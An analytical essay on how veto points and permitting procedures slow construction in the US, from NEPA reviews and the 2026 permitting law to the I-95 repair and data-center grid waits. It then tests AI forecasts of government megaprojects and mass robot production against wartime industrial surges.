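In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. He argues that the number of veto players often matters less than how far apart their preferences are. Suppose three officials must agree on a bridge budget. They would ideally spend $2 billion, $4 billion and $6 billion, and each prefers whatever is closer to their own figure. If the present budget is $3 billion, nothing can change, because the first official will block any increase and the other two will block any cut. If the present budget is zero, all three would rather have any amount below $4 billion than nothing. Adding a fourth official who wants $5 billion would make no difference in either case.

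An emergency can speed up a decision without removing anyone's veto, by making the present situation bad for everybody. Congress kept its powers in the summer of 1940, but after the fall of France few members still preferred a small army.

Francis Fukuyama uses "vetocracy" to describe a system in which many actors can block a decision and few can force one through. The term also covers people who have no formal veto but can sue or demand another study until a project becomes too expensive. City Journal's *Is American Government in Decay* summarizes his argument that American checks and balances give special interests too many chances to stop necessary and popular reforms. Fukuyama warned in The American Interest's *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (2013) that reform might not be possible without "a major disruption of the political order".

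In *The Procedure Fetish*, the law professor Nicholas Bagley (2019) doubts that the procedures agencies must follow before acting do much for the agencies' legitimacy or to protect them from industry influence. Lawyers commonly defend the procedures on both grounds. Bagley points out that some Republicans have tried to weaken agencies by promoting bills that add procedures, and he thinks his fellow liberals weaken agencies in the same way without meaning to.

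Two books published in 2025 brought this argument to a wider public. In *Why Nothing Works*, Marc Dunkelman describes two impulses among American progressives, one to give government the power to do large things and the other to protect people from that power. He argues that the protective impulse has dominated since the 1970s. In *Abundance*, Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that liberals now attach so many goals and reviews to each project that they can't build the housing, railways and clean energy they want. All of these writers chose striking examples of procedure at its worst, so we can't use those examples to estimate how much of a typical delay procedure causes.

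### The environmental review, step by step

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes agencies examine the harm a project might do, but doesn't forbid them to go ahead. The process runs as follows:

1. The agency decides whether the law applies. A project on private land, with private money and only state and local permits, needs no federal review.
2. The agency chooses a level of review. A categorical exclusion covers kinds of action that normally have no significant effect. An environmental assessment is a shorter study for cases in which a significant effect is unlikely or uncertain. An environmental impact statement is the full study, for projects likely to have significant effects.
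3. For a full statement, the agency publishes a notice of intent and asks the public and other agencies what it should examine.
4. The agency publishes a draft that compares the project with alternatives, and the public comments on it.
5. The agency answers the comments in a final statement and then issues its decision.
6. Opponents can sue, usually on the ground that the agency overlooked or barely studied some effect.

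Most projects skip nearly all of this. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) found that agencies used categorical exclusions for 91 percent of energy-related actions. Full statements make up only about 1 percent of all reviews, according to the White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025). But that 1 percent includes many of the largest projects, so the figure understates how much construction full statements affect.

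The often-cited figure of four and a half years for a review is the average time from the notice of intent to the decision for statements finished between 2010 and 2018. A few very slow reviews raised that average, and the median was about three and a half years. In 2024 the median was 2.2 years, down 28 percent since 2020 when measured the same way. It is not quite comparable with the earlier figures because it counts only to the final statement, shortly before the decision. In 2023 Congress set a general limit of two years, along with page limits, and the Council on Environmental Quality expected the time to keep falling.

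### Seven County and the permitting law of 2026

An agency that expects a lawsuit has a reason to study everything a judge might ask about. In May 2025 the Supreme Court tried to weaken that incentive in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, its first case on the scope of these reviews in two decades. The case concerned a proposed 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote basin in Utah. The federal railway regulator had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found that it did not adequately cover the extra drilling and refining the railway might cause. All eight justices who took part sided with the regulator. The majority held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that judges should normally accept its reasonable choices about how much detail to include.

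Congress went further in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026. Four senators had introduced it only nine weeks earlier, but Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, describes it as the result of years of lobbying. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) sets out the main changes:

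| | Before | Under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue over a review | Up to six years | 150 days |
| Who can sue | Anyone claiming injury | Those directly harmed who raised the issue in the comment period |
| If a judge finds a flaw | The judge could cancel the approval or halt construction | The agency corrects the review while work continues |

In *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, Sankar (2026), writing for the environmental law group Earthjustice, argues that the review law will be almost impossible to enforce without real court remedies. C2ES Action (2026), a climate group that supported the bill, commissioned a legal memo that found the risks smaller than seventeen state attorneys general had feared. The memo's main reassurance is that judges can still enforce the other laws under which agencies grant permits, most of which the bill leaves largely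 unchanged. Even if that is right, it does not answer Sankar's point about the review itself, because an agency can now do a poor review with less risk to the project.

The new law also sets deadlines for almost every stage of a review. If an agency misses one for long enough, its head cannot travel more than 25 miles from headquarters. A staff shortage is not an accepted excuse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* argues that such deadlines are unlikely to help much. Faster reviews may also lead to more lawsuits. The R Street Institute (2021) reported that agencies with short reviews, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to be sued. But this may be because the Forest Service makes unusually contentious decisions, such as where to allow logging.

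Estimates of how much delay lawsuits cause differ widely. Joule Post cites a study by Resources for the Future, a research institute, of solar and wind projects that had completed full environmental impact statements. Opponents sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects. The projects that drew lawsuits took 53 months to reach operation, against 38 months for the rest. If lawsuits caused the whole gap, they added about 5 months to the average solar project studied and 7 or 8 months to the average wind project. The true effect is probably smaller, since a project that attracts a lawsuit is likely to have other problems too. But the study could not count projects that developers never proposed because they feared a lawsuit.

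The Breakthrough Institute, which favors faster building, gives a much higher figure for energy projects, 3.9 years. It looked only at cases that reached an appeals court, which are the longest, and counted the time from the finished review to the end of the appeal. Builders could sometimes keep working during the case, so the figure better reflects how long a lawsuit lasted than how much it delayed the project. Agencies won 71 percent of these cases.

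### Twelve days on Interstate 95

On 11 June 2023 a tanker truck full of gasoline caught fire under Interstate 95 in northeast Philadelphia. One side of the highway collapsed, and the fire damaged the other side so badly that crews had to demolish it. About 160,000 vehicles a day had used the road. Officials first expected the repair to take months, but traffic was moving again on 23 June.

| | Ordinary highway project | Interstate 95 repair |
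|---|---|---|
| Choosing a contractor | Firms submit competing bids | The state hired firms already working nearby |
| Design | Engineers finish most plans before bidding | Engineers designed the repair during demolition |
| Environmental review | Often years for a major new road | Existing exemption for emergency repairs |
| Land | The state may have to buy it | The state already owned it |
| Money | The project waits for a place in the budget | The state released $7 million at once, and federal aid followed |
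| Working hours | Mostly ordinary shifts | Day and night |

Governor Josh Shapiro's emergency proclamation let the state skip bidding and other contracting procedures. Klein and Thompson report an official's estimate that these steps would normally have taken 12 to 24 months. Shapiro did not need to waive the environmental review, because federal rules already exempt emergency repairs that put a road back where it was. The work still used union crews and needed engineers' approval.

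The road that opened on 23 June was temporary. Crews had filled the gap with lightweight gravel made from recycled glass and paved six lanes on top, two fewer than before. They then built the permanent bridge in stages around the traffic, finishing in 2024. Pennsylvania was also lucky that suitable contractors were close by. They were there partly because the state had been rebuilding other stretches of the same highway for more than a decade under the ordinary rules.

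A repair also avoids the questions that slow a new highway. Planners had decided decades earlier where the road should go and whose homes it would replace, and after the fire almost nobody wanted it to stay closed. The case is good evidence that contracting rules can add a year or more to work that crews are ready to start, but not that environmental review causes delay, since review did not delay the repair. It also doesn't show that states should give up competitive bidding. Britain's rushed purchases of protective equipment in 2020 show how much money a buyer can waste without the usual checks.

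### What the rules prevent, and other reasons for delay

Many of the procedures that now slow construction were a response to real abuses. In the 1950s and 1960s, highway and urban renewal agencies could clear a neighborhood after little more than a public hearing. The Department of Transportation estimates that interstate construction displaced more than a million people. Planners often chose Black neighborhoods, such as Rondo in St. Paul, Minnesota, where land was cheap and residents had little political power. Protests stopped some of the later highways, and Congress gave opponents new legal tools, including environmental review. A full account of these procedures would include the neighborhoods and wetlands that agencies spared because they knew someone could sue. Those are harder to count than months of delay, and nobody has a good estimate of them.

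Courts can also protect builders from the government. In August 2025 the Trump administration ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm near Rhode Island that had its permits and was about 80 percent complete. A federal judge let construction resume a month later. The 2026 law better protects existing permits from such reversals.

The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends environmental regulation, concludes from earlier research that reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. It argues partly that up to 98 percent of decisions avoid the longest kind of review, but most of those decisions are minor. Studies of how agencies work offer better support. John Ruple and colleagues examined more than 41,000 Forest Service decisions and traced many delays to shortages of staff and money, and to applicants who were slow to supply information. Hiring more reviewers might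 help with these problems, which a deadline can't fix.

Two large energy projects show how much the cause of delay can vary. The developers of SunZia, a 550-mile power line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied to cross federal land in 2008 and received final approval only in 2023, after a long dispute that included military objections to a route near a missile range. They expected construction to take about three years. The owners of the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia applied for a license for two new reactors in 2008 and received it in early 2012. The first reactor was due in 2016 but did not enter service until July 2023. Unfinished designs, inexperienced suppliers and poor workmanship caused much of the delay, and Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt during construction. American companies had built few reactors in the previous thirty years, so many of the people who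 knew how had retired.

Abolishing every permit could have saved the SunZia power line more than a decade. Doing so would have saved the Vogtle nuclear plant at most four years, and perhaps less, because the owners prepared the site while regulators studied the application. Procedure seems to matter most for projects such as power lines, which use familiar technology but cross land that many people own or care about.

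### Data centers and the wait for electricity

AI companies have the money and the motive to build as fast as they can, so their data centers are a useful test of how fast peacetime projects can move. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, then doubled the number in about three more months.

xAI built Colossus in an empty appliance factory, so it did not have to put up a building. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. Like the road crews in Philadelphia, it saved time by using a temporary substitute for the slowest part. xAI ran the turbines without air pollution permits, arguing that temporary equipment did not need them. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 turbines near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood that already had heavy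 industrial pollution, and the NAACP, a civil rights organization, threatened to sue. In July 2025, about a year after the first turbines arrived, the county approved 15 of them. The four-month record therefore depended partly on running the turbines before anyone had settled whether that was legal.

Permanent power takes much longer. About 2,290 gigawatts of power plants and storage were waiting to connect to the American grid at the end of 2024, nearly twice the combined capacity of all the plants then operating, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures reported by Joule Post. The median project built between 2018 and 2024 had taken about four and a half years from its connection request to operation, and waits had passed eight years in the region run by PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic. Part of the delay is procedural, because grid operators have to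 study how each new plant would affect the others, and part comes from a shortage of transformers, large gas turbines and power lines.

Faster environmental reviews will help only the projects that are waiting for them. If a power plant waits 4.5 years for a grid connection and its review takes 2.2 of those years, abolishing the review would save no time. Reviews often do delay new power lines, though, and building those lines sooner could shorten power plants' wait for a connection. The 2026 law gives federal officials more authority to choose routes for some large lines. *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026) reports that even environmental groups that fought the law consider its transmission provisions vital.

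Most data centers are on private land and need mainly state and local permission, so the new law does little to overcome local opposition. Public land is an exception, and in Utah, where the federal government owns most of the land, the law could speed up data centers and make them harder to oppose, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump signs Mike Lee’s bill that could make it harder to stop* (2026).

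On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states that would restrict construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

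Some of these objections can be negotiated. The new federal law has provisions meant to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need, which could ease worries about bills. More staff or better software could shorten a permit review without changing its result, but voters who understand a proposal and don't want it would still have to be persuaded, paid or overruled. Companies can also look for another town, so how much local opposition slows the industry will depend on how many places with enough electricity are still willing to accept data centers.

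## How AI scenarios use the wartime comparison

Voters can block a data center in their own town, as many did in November 2026. Several AI forecasts assume that a government would stop allowing this if it saw AI as a matter of national survival, much as the US government stopped carmakers from making civilian cars in 1942. The forecasters also use the factories of the 1940s to estimate how quickly industry could build robots once such obstacles were removed.

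### A government project that starts late

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence. The forecast appears in *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected officials to ignore the danger for years and then act all at once. In his scenario, the leading AI companies would "voluntarily" merge, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thinks the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's contracts with Boeing more than outright nationalization.

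Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the spring of 2020. In late February the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. He also cites the atomic bomb project. Leo Szilard, the physicist who drafted Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, believed that slow officials had delayed the project by at least a year.

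Both cases show that a government can change its mind quickly, but Congress can approve money much faster than anyone can build things with it. The relief money of 2020 went out within weeks, while the first vaccine took until December. Groves had nearly all the money he wanted and still needed 34 months. The trillion-dollar data center that Aschenbrenner expects "in record-speed" has to be built, so the plants at Oak Ridge are a better comparison for it than the relief payments.

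The atomic bomb project is also a poor guide to how Congress would behave, because very few members knew what they were funding. Spending trillions of dollars would be impossible to hide, so Congress would have to vote on it openly, and it would probably approve the money only after a shock as visible to the public as the pandemic was. Aschenbrenner expects AI to cause one, perhaps by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by hacking a critical system.

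His dates have not passed yet. Officials did move fast in 2026, when they put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model days after its release, as Binder mentions. But they could restrict the model by issuing an order, without the factories needed to build a product.

### The AI Manhattan Project so far

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made an AI Manhattan Project its top recommendation to Congress. The Department of Energy repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project in 2025. In July of that year, Berg and Ho of the research group Epoch AI estimated how large a training run (the computation that produces an AI model) an AI Manhattan Project could carry out by the end of 2027.

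Berg and Ho assumed that the US government would pool the country's AI chips and spend up to 0.8 percent of GDP a year, the Apollo program's share at its peak, or about $244 billion today. Three years of that spending would buy enough chips to do 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations in 100 days. They got a similar figure, 3 × 10²⁹, by projecting the chipmaker Nvidia's sales. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹, which is about 10,000 times the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the trend. Pooling the chips would by itself bring progress forward by about a year.

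The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho therefore propose using gas plants that companies already plan to finish in 2027, with the Defense Production Act giving their orders priority. They assume investment and political support, and do not predict that the project will happen.

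The government has not started anything on that scale. The nearest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to promote the use of AI in science. In July 2026 officials announced just over $5 billion for it, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). That is about 4 percent of what one year of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be today. The program gives scientists data, computing power and research grants, but does not merge the AI companies. Officials use much bolder language on the government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, where they describe a race for superintelligence that America intends to win and present the Genesis Mission as the flagship program for science.

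Private investors have supplied much of the money instead. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But AI companies still compete for chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, OpenAI was using only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half.

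Training runs have also stayed far below what Berg and Ho thought possible. The largest that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, one four-hundredth of Berg and Ho's figure. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, closing that gap would take 3.7 years. Growth has not been steady, however. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains why OpenAI used less computation for the newer model. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to have capacity for more than 225 runs of GPT-4's size each month by the end of 2027. It could then do about 740 in 100 days, compared with Berg and Ho's 10,000. Lee assumes more precise arithmetic than they do, which may account for a factor of two in the difference.

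Berg and Ho's estimate depended on pooling that never happened, so these comparisons don't refute it. Some critics doubt that such a project is desirable. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

### A billion robots from car factories

Todd estimates how many robots the world could make if it converted its car factories, as Detroit converted to tanks and planes. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kilograms each, they weigh 135 billion kilograms, as much as 1.7 billion robots of 80 kilograms. Todd assumes the conversion would lose half of this capacity, which leaves about 840 million robots a year. He rounds this to a billion and thinks the world might reach that rate in under five years.

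Todd expects people to want that many because robots would be cheap. A humanoid robot cost about $100,000 when he wrote. If costs fall by a fifth each time production doubles, as they did for solar panels, ten doublings would bring the price to about $10,000. A robot that worked around the clock for three years would then cost about 40 cents an hour, or less than a dollar with maintenance and electricity. This applies only to robots that can replace a human worker, and he says today's robots cannot.

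Readers raised several objections under *Once robots can do physical jobs*. One was that people will still want cars, so perhaps only half of the factories would convert. Another was that robots have more joints and motors than cars, and Todd agreed that he should have allowed for twice as much processing per kilogram. Together these changes cut the total to about 210 million robots a year, which is still a very large number. A different reader worried that batteries for a billion robots might require ten times the world's current lithium production.

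A reader of Todd's blog, who seems to know manufacturing, made a more serious objection. Car plants depend on suppliers that make pumps, seats and gauges, while robots need different parts, made to finer tolerances. The reader thought it would take 20 years to get robots from the laboratory to mass production. That figure is only an opinion, but the wartime record supports the point about parts. Ford had plenty of production capacity in 1941, measured by weight, yet its carmaking habits caused trouble at Willow Run.

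Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s first author, also replied to Todd. He began with a world in which people run the factories and treat robots as the key to winning a war. After a quick look at the data, he guessed that wartime production of combat aircraft had grown tenfold in its first year or two, then about doubled each year. He inferred that robot production might grow tenfold a year "for a couple years". But he then suggested going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years, which requires tenfold growth every year. Todd answered that American industry hadn't quite achieved that. It fell far short, as aircraft output rose about 16-fold between 1939 and 1944, while Kokotajlo's path requires a 100,000-fold rise.

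If output multiplies by *m* each year, the time needed is

years = ln(final output ÷ initial output) ÷ ln *m*

| Annual production multiplier | Source of the rate | Years from 10,000 to 1 billion robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Kokotajlo's guess | 5.0 |
| 4.65 | American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 7.5 |
| 4.47 | American tanks, Second World War | 7.7 |
| 2.8 | American fighters, Second World War | 11.2 |
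| 2 | Todd's figure for Tesla in its fast years | 16.6 |

Even at the slower wartime growth rates, robot production would reach a billion a year within about a decade, but no wartime industry kept growing for that long. Production of synthetic rubber, the fastest-growing industry in the table, rose about 90-fold in three years from a tiny base. Starting from a higher output of 200,000 robots a year would shorten the time needed to reach a billion a year at the fighter rate from 11.2 years to 8.3.

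Kokotajlo guessed that the work would take about one year if superintelligence directed it. An AI that had studied the records of companies such as Tesla, Ford and SpaceX might need a week to plan how to convert existing factories. Carrying out the plan might take six months and bring production to a million robots a year. Production would then have to grow a thousandfold in the other six months, and he gives no schedule for that growth. He calls these numbers "wild guesses".

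Kokotajlo also points out that SpaceX seems to work about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, so the usual bottlenecks can't be as strict as people believe. This is good evidence that Blue Origin could go faster, but weak evidence about whether SpaceX could. A forecast about superintelligence depends on how much faster the best company could go.

### What earlier surges imply for robots

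Denain and Rivière, also at Epoch AI, made the most careful version of the comparison in April 2026. They assumed that ordinary engineers and managers would run the factories, and they left out robots that build other robots. The table gives the annual production multiplier before and after each surge in demand, and the last column divides the second multiplier by the first.

| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
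|---|---|---|---|
| American fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, worldwide, since the invasion of Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and EU artillery shells, since the invasion of Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

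Denain and Rivière conclude that surges in demand speed up growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases. Rubber and drones fall outside that range. Rubber production started from almost nothing. The drone figure is odd because Ukraine went from small workshops to making more than 2 million of these drones a year. The world total may therefore include many ordinary drones. The figure for shells looks a little high against later data, which show American output growing by about a quarter a year since 2022 and European output by about 60 percent.

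Denain and Rivière forecast robot production by multiplying current growth by the same range, 1.4 to 2.2. Output of four-legged robots has been doubling every 10 months, or growing 2.3-fold a year, so their method gives growth of 3.2- to 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling every five to seven months. Six cases are too few to establish such a rule, and the result depends heavily on an industry's initial growth rate. That is a particular problem for humanoids, because manufacturers made only about 16,000 in 2025, mostly for research and marketing, and production was doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière assume that this doubling time will lengthen to nine months by the end of 2027.

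They then check the forecast against what a factory needs. Converting an existing American car plant can take six to ten months, about as long as the fastest new factories in China take to build. Ford's Louisville plant switched from gasoline to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, some 40,000 people to build them, and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Willow Run alone had to recruit tens of thousands of workers, so a labor shortage need not delay the plan.

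Gearboxes are a tighter limit. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, and a precision gearbox, or reducer, trades speed for the force needed to move a limb. The humanoid in the study uses six of one important type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for only 500,000 robots a year even if all of them went into humanoids. Todd's billion robots would need 6 billion, or 2,000 times current annual output, and converting a car assembly line would not produce them.

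Denain and Rivière think gearbox production could grow 10- to 30-fold under a surge in demand, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. A tenfold rise in three years means growing about 2.2-fold a year. Machine tools limited American munitions output much as gearboxes would limit humanoid output, and machine-tool shipments grew about 1.9-fold a year between 1939 and 1942. The lower end of the range is therefore close to the wartime rate, while the upper end requires much faster growth.

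If demand jumps at the end of 2027, they expect the following annual rates of production by the end of 2030:

| | Achievable | Plausible | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The estimate based on past surges alone was 10 to 30 million humanoids. The lower forecast allows for building factories and making gearboxes, which would take most of the first year. Going from 10 million humanoids a year to a billion would take another three years at the tank rate or four and a half at the fighter rate.

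### Robots that build more robots

*AI 2027* reaches similar numbers much sooner. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones, where an AI acts as central planner and the governments waive most rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for high pay. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. That number is remarkable because the robots are good enough to build factories. The world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, but they are mostly vacuum cleaners.

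Denain and Rivière estimate that making that many humanoids would take about three years, with some luck. The scenario's forecasters allow about one year, or about a third as long, which is the same ratio they apply to Willow Run. Most of the difference comes from the forecasters' belief in superhuman management. Denain and Rivière deliberately left this out of their estimate, so neither forecast can be used to check the other.

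The next step in the scenario goes beyond wartime conversion because robots, unlike bombers, could build more factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages that the resulting growth might go through. At first, AI directs human workers, using phones and sensors to advise each one. Robots then take over the physical work and build more robots. Finally, very small machines do the building.

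For the first stage, Forethought multiplies a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run companies and a twofold gain from office workers moving to manual jobs, and rounds the result to ten. The threefold gain comes from comparing the best firms with the average. Wartime evidence gives some support for a gain from better management, since productivity rose by up to a quarter after TWI's short courses. But the best firms also have better machines and products, which advice would not supply.

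Forethought estimates the doubling time of the robots in two ways. The first is based on how long factories take to produce goods worth as much as the factories themselves. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the published figures are in billions, evidently by mistake), which suggests about two years. Better management by AI would cut this to a year or less. The second is based on how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that did the work of six people on $40,000 a year would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories in a hurry would lengthen that to between one and two years, and cheap AI labor would shorten it to about one.

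The main text of *The Industrial Explosion* gives an initial doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years", and Forethought calls the piece a rough research note. The difference matters because growth compounds. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, output rises 512-fold in five and a quarter years. If it starts at three years and halves only after five doublings, the first 32-fold rise takes fifteen years.

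Forethought thinks robots might eventually double in number in days or weeks. It compares them to fruit flies, which can double in days, and rats, which can double in about six weeks. Forethought calls this an upper bound on speed, but the animals only show that such growth is possible and don't rule out faster growth. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* made this objection and found the whole forecast too slow for superintelligence. The comparison could also make the forecast too fast, because animals don't have to make steel or computer chips to reproduce.

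Binder uses records of what American industries buy from one another, rather than comparisons with animals. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and military planners later used it to study how fast industry could remobilize for a war with the Soviet Union. Binder's estimate of yearly doubling applies to an automated economy that reinvests everything it makes. Today's economy would first have to build the machines that make other machines, so overall output would take several years to double. Electricity would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

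An automated economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months, according to Binder. The United States devoted about 40 percent of GDP to the military in 1943 and 1944, so reinvesting half is not far beyond what a rich country has managed. But the wartime effort lasted only a few years, and Americans expected it to end.

### What the forecasts take for granted

Weapons makers in the 1940s had a guaranteed buyer, which robot makers do not have yet. The American robot company Agility built a factory with a stated target of 10,000 humanoids a year, but it makes only about 150 to 500. Todd thinks that early profit margins of 90 percent or more would attract investors. That might happen, but only after the robots work well. Even during a war, shell makers have recently refused to expand without long contracts. Denain and Rivière simply assume a surge in demand, while in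 *AI 2027* an arms race helps to create it.

Forecasters disagree about how much a robot plant would differ from a car plant. Kokotajlo points out that Tesla makes both cars and robots from similar motors, batteries and sensors, and that neither needs a clean room. He has in mind a crude robot that might wear out after a year and work slowly with thick fingers. Such a robot would be much easier to mass-produce than one with a humanlike hand, which could triple the number of gearboxes. But it would also do fewer jobs, so it would not sell a billion units a year. By contrast, the Liberty ship's designers could accept an old-fashioned engine because a slow ship could still do the job of carrying cargo.

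Governments would also have to permit all this. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that they would agree because a rival's economy might be growing by 50 percent a year while theirs grew by 25, and because a superintelligent AI would be a very good lobbyist. Binder expects regulation to slow the robots but not stop them, since any state or country that allowed them would grow rich. These arguments about competition between governments are reasonable, but they are weaker for the first year or two, when the rewards would still be uncertain and the opposition would already exist. A forecast of one year instead of three depends on that early period. Even in the autumn of 1941, with most of Europe under German control, American carmakers were still making cars for civilians.

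Special economic zones are meant to get around this problem. Alexander suggests giving the AIs some empty desert to fill with factories. But he also expects the AIs to start in existing car plants, probably around Detroit, with human workers. Residents there would have a say from the beginning, and a legislature would have to create the zones.

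## Whether slow change in AI scenarios is a limit or a choice

In many AI scenarios, research speeds up greatly while building sites, hospitals and governments keep working at close to their present speed. Some of the slower work takes time because of physics or biology, and some because people have decided that it should.

### Adding up the steps

If the steps of a project must follow one another, the total time is

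total time = *d*₁/*s*₁ + *d*₂/*s*₂ + … + *d*ₙ/*s*ₙ

Here *d* is how long a step normally takes and *s* is how many times faster it becomes. A step that can't be sped up has an *s* of 1, and an eliminated step drops out of the sum. Where steps overlap, the formula includes only those on the critical path.

The table applies the formula to an imaginary vaccine program. The durations are invented, in months.

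| Step | Ordinary program | No procedural delay | Research 100 times faster as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and design | 36 | 36 | 0.4 |
| Waiting for funds, reviews and permits | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Human trials | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Building factories and making doses | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Vaccinating people | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 96 | 72 | 36.4 |

Abolishing the procedural delay saves a quarter of the time. Speeding up research a hundredfold saves almost three more years, but the whole program is still only 2.6 times as fast as at first. Instant research would save just eleven more days, while shortening the trials by a third would save six months. Real COVID-19 vaccines followed this pattern. Moderna designed its vaccine in two days and spent most of the eleven-month program on testing.

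Procedure also takes up a larger share of a program's time when research is faster. It takes up 25 percent of the ordinary program, but would take up 40 percent if research sped up a hundredfold and the procedures stayed the same.

The economists Jones and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy, arguing that tasks that still depend on slowly improving human labor hold back growth. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 percent, mainly because the blogger expects AI to be more general-purpose than Jones does. The blogger also points out that Jones assumes a fixed set of necessary tasks. But people sometimes save time by dropping a step, as when makers of mRNA vaccines no longer had to grow the virus.

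### Why the limits might last

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform society over decades. They divide the process into stages, each with its own speed limits. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, individuals start using them, and organizations eventually change how they work. The last stage can be the slowest. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan compares this stage to the electrification of factories. Factory owners gained most from electric motors only after they had rearranged their buildings and work to suit the motors.

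The slides also argue that AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. Learning by doing is slowest in safety-critical uses such as self-driving cars, which took decades. In these uses, a developer needs a good record in small trials before anyone will accept larger ones.

Kapoor and Narayanan treat some delays as man-made. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they complain that decades of added veto points and procedures have weakened the American government, as Fukuyama does in his writing on vetocracy. They also point out that an attacker can use a new AI capability without waiting for an organization to adopt it. Slow adoption may therefore delay the benefits of AI, including better defenses, more than the harm.

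Timothy Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, reaches a similar view from watching companies try to sell robots. In Asterisk, he and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, debated when AI will become self-sufficient. A self-sufficient AI could run the mines, factories and power plants it needs, and keep growing, even if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he sees less than a 10 percent chance of it happening within 20.

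One of Lee's examples is the robotaxi company Waymo. It has working cars, but he expects it to need years to build enough of them and get permission to run them in more places. A decade ago its software already handled about 99 percent of situations correctly, but people found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent, because that meant cutting failures a hundredfold.

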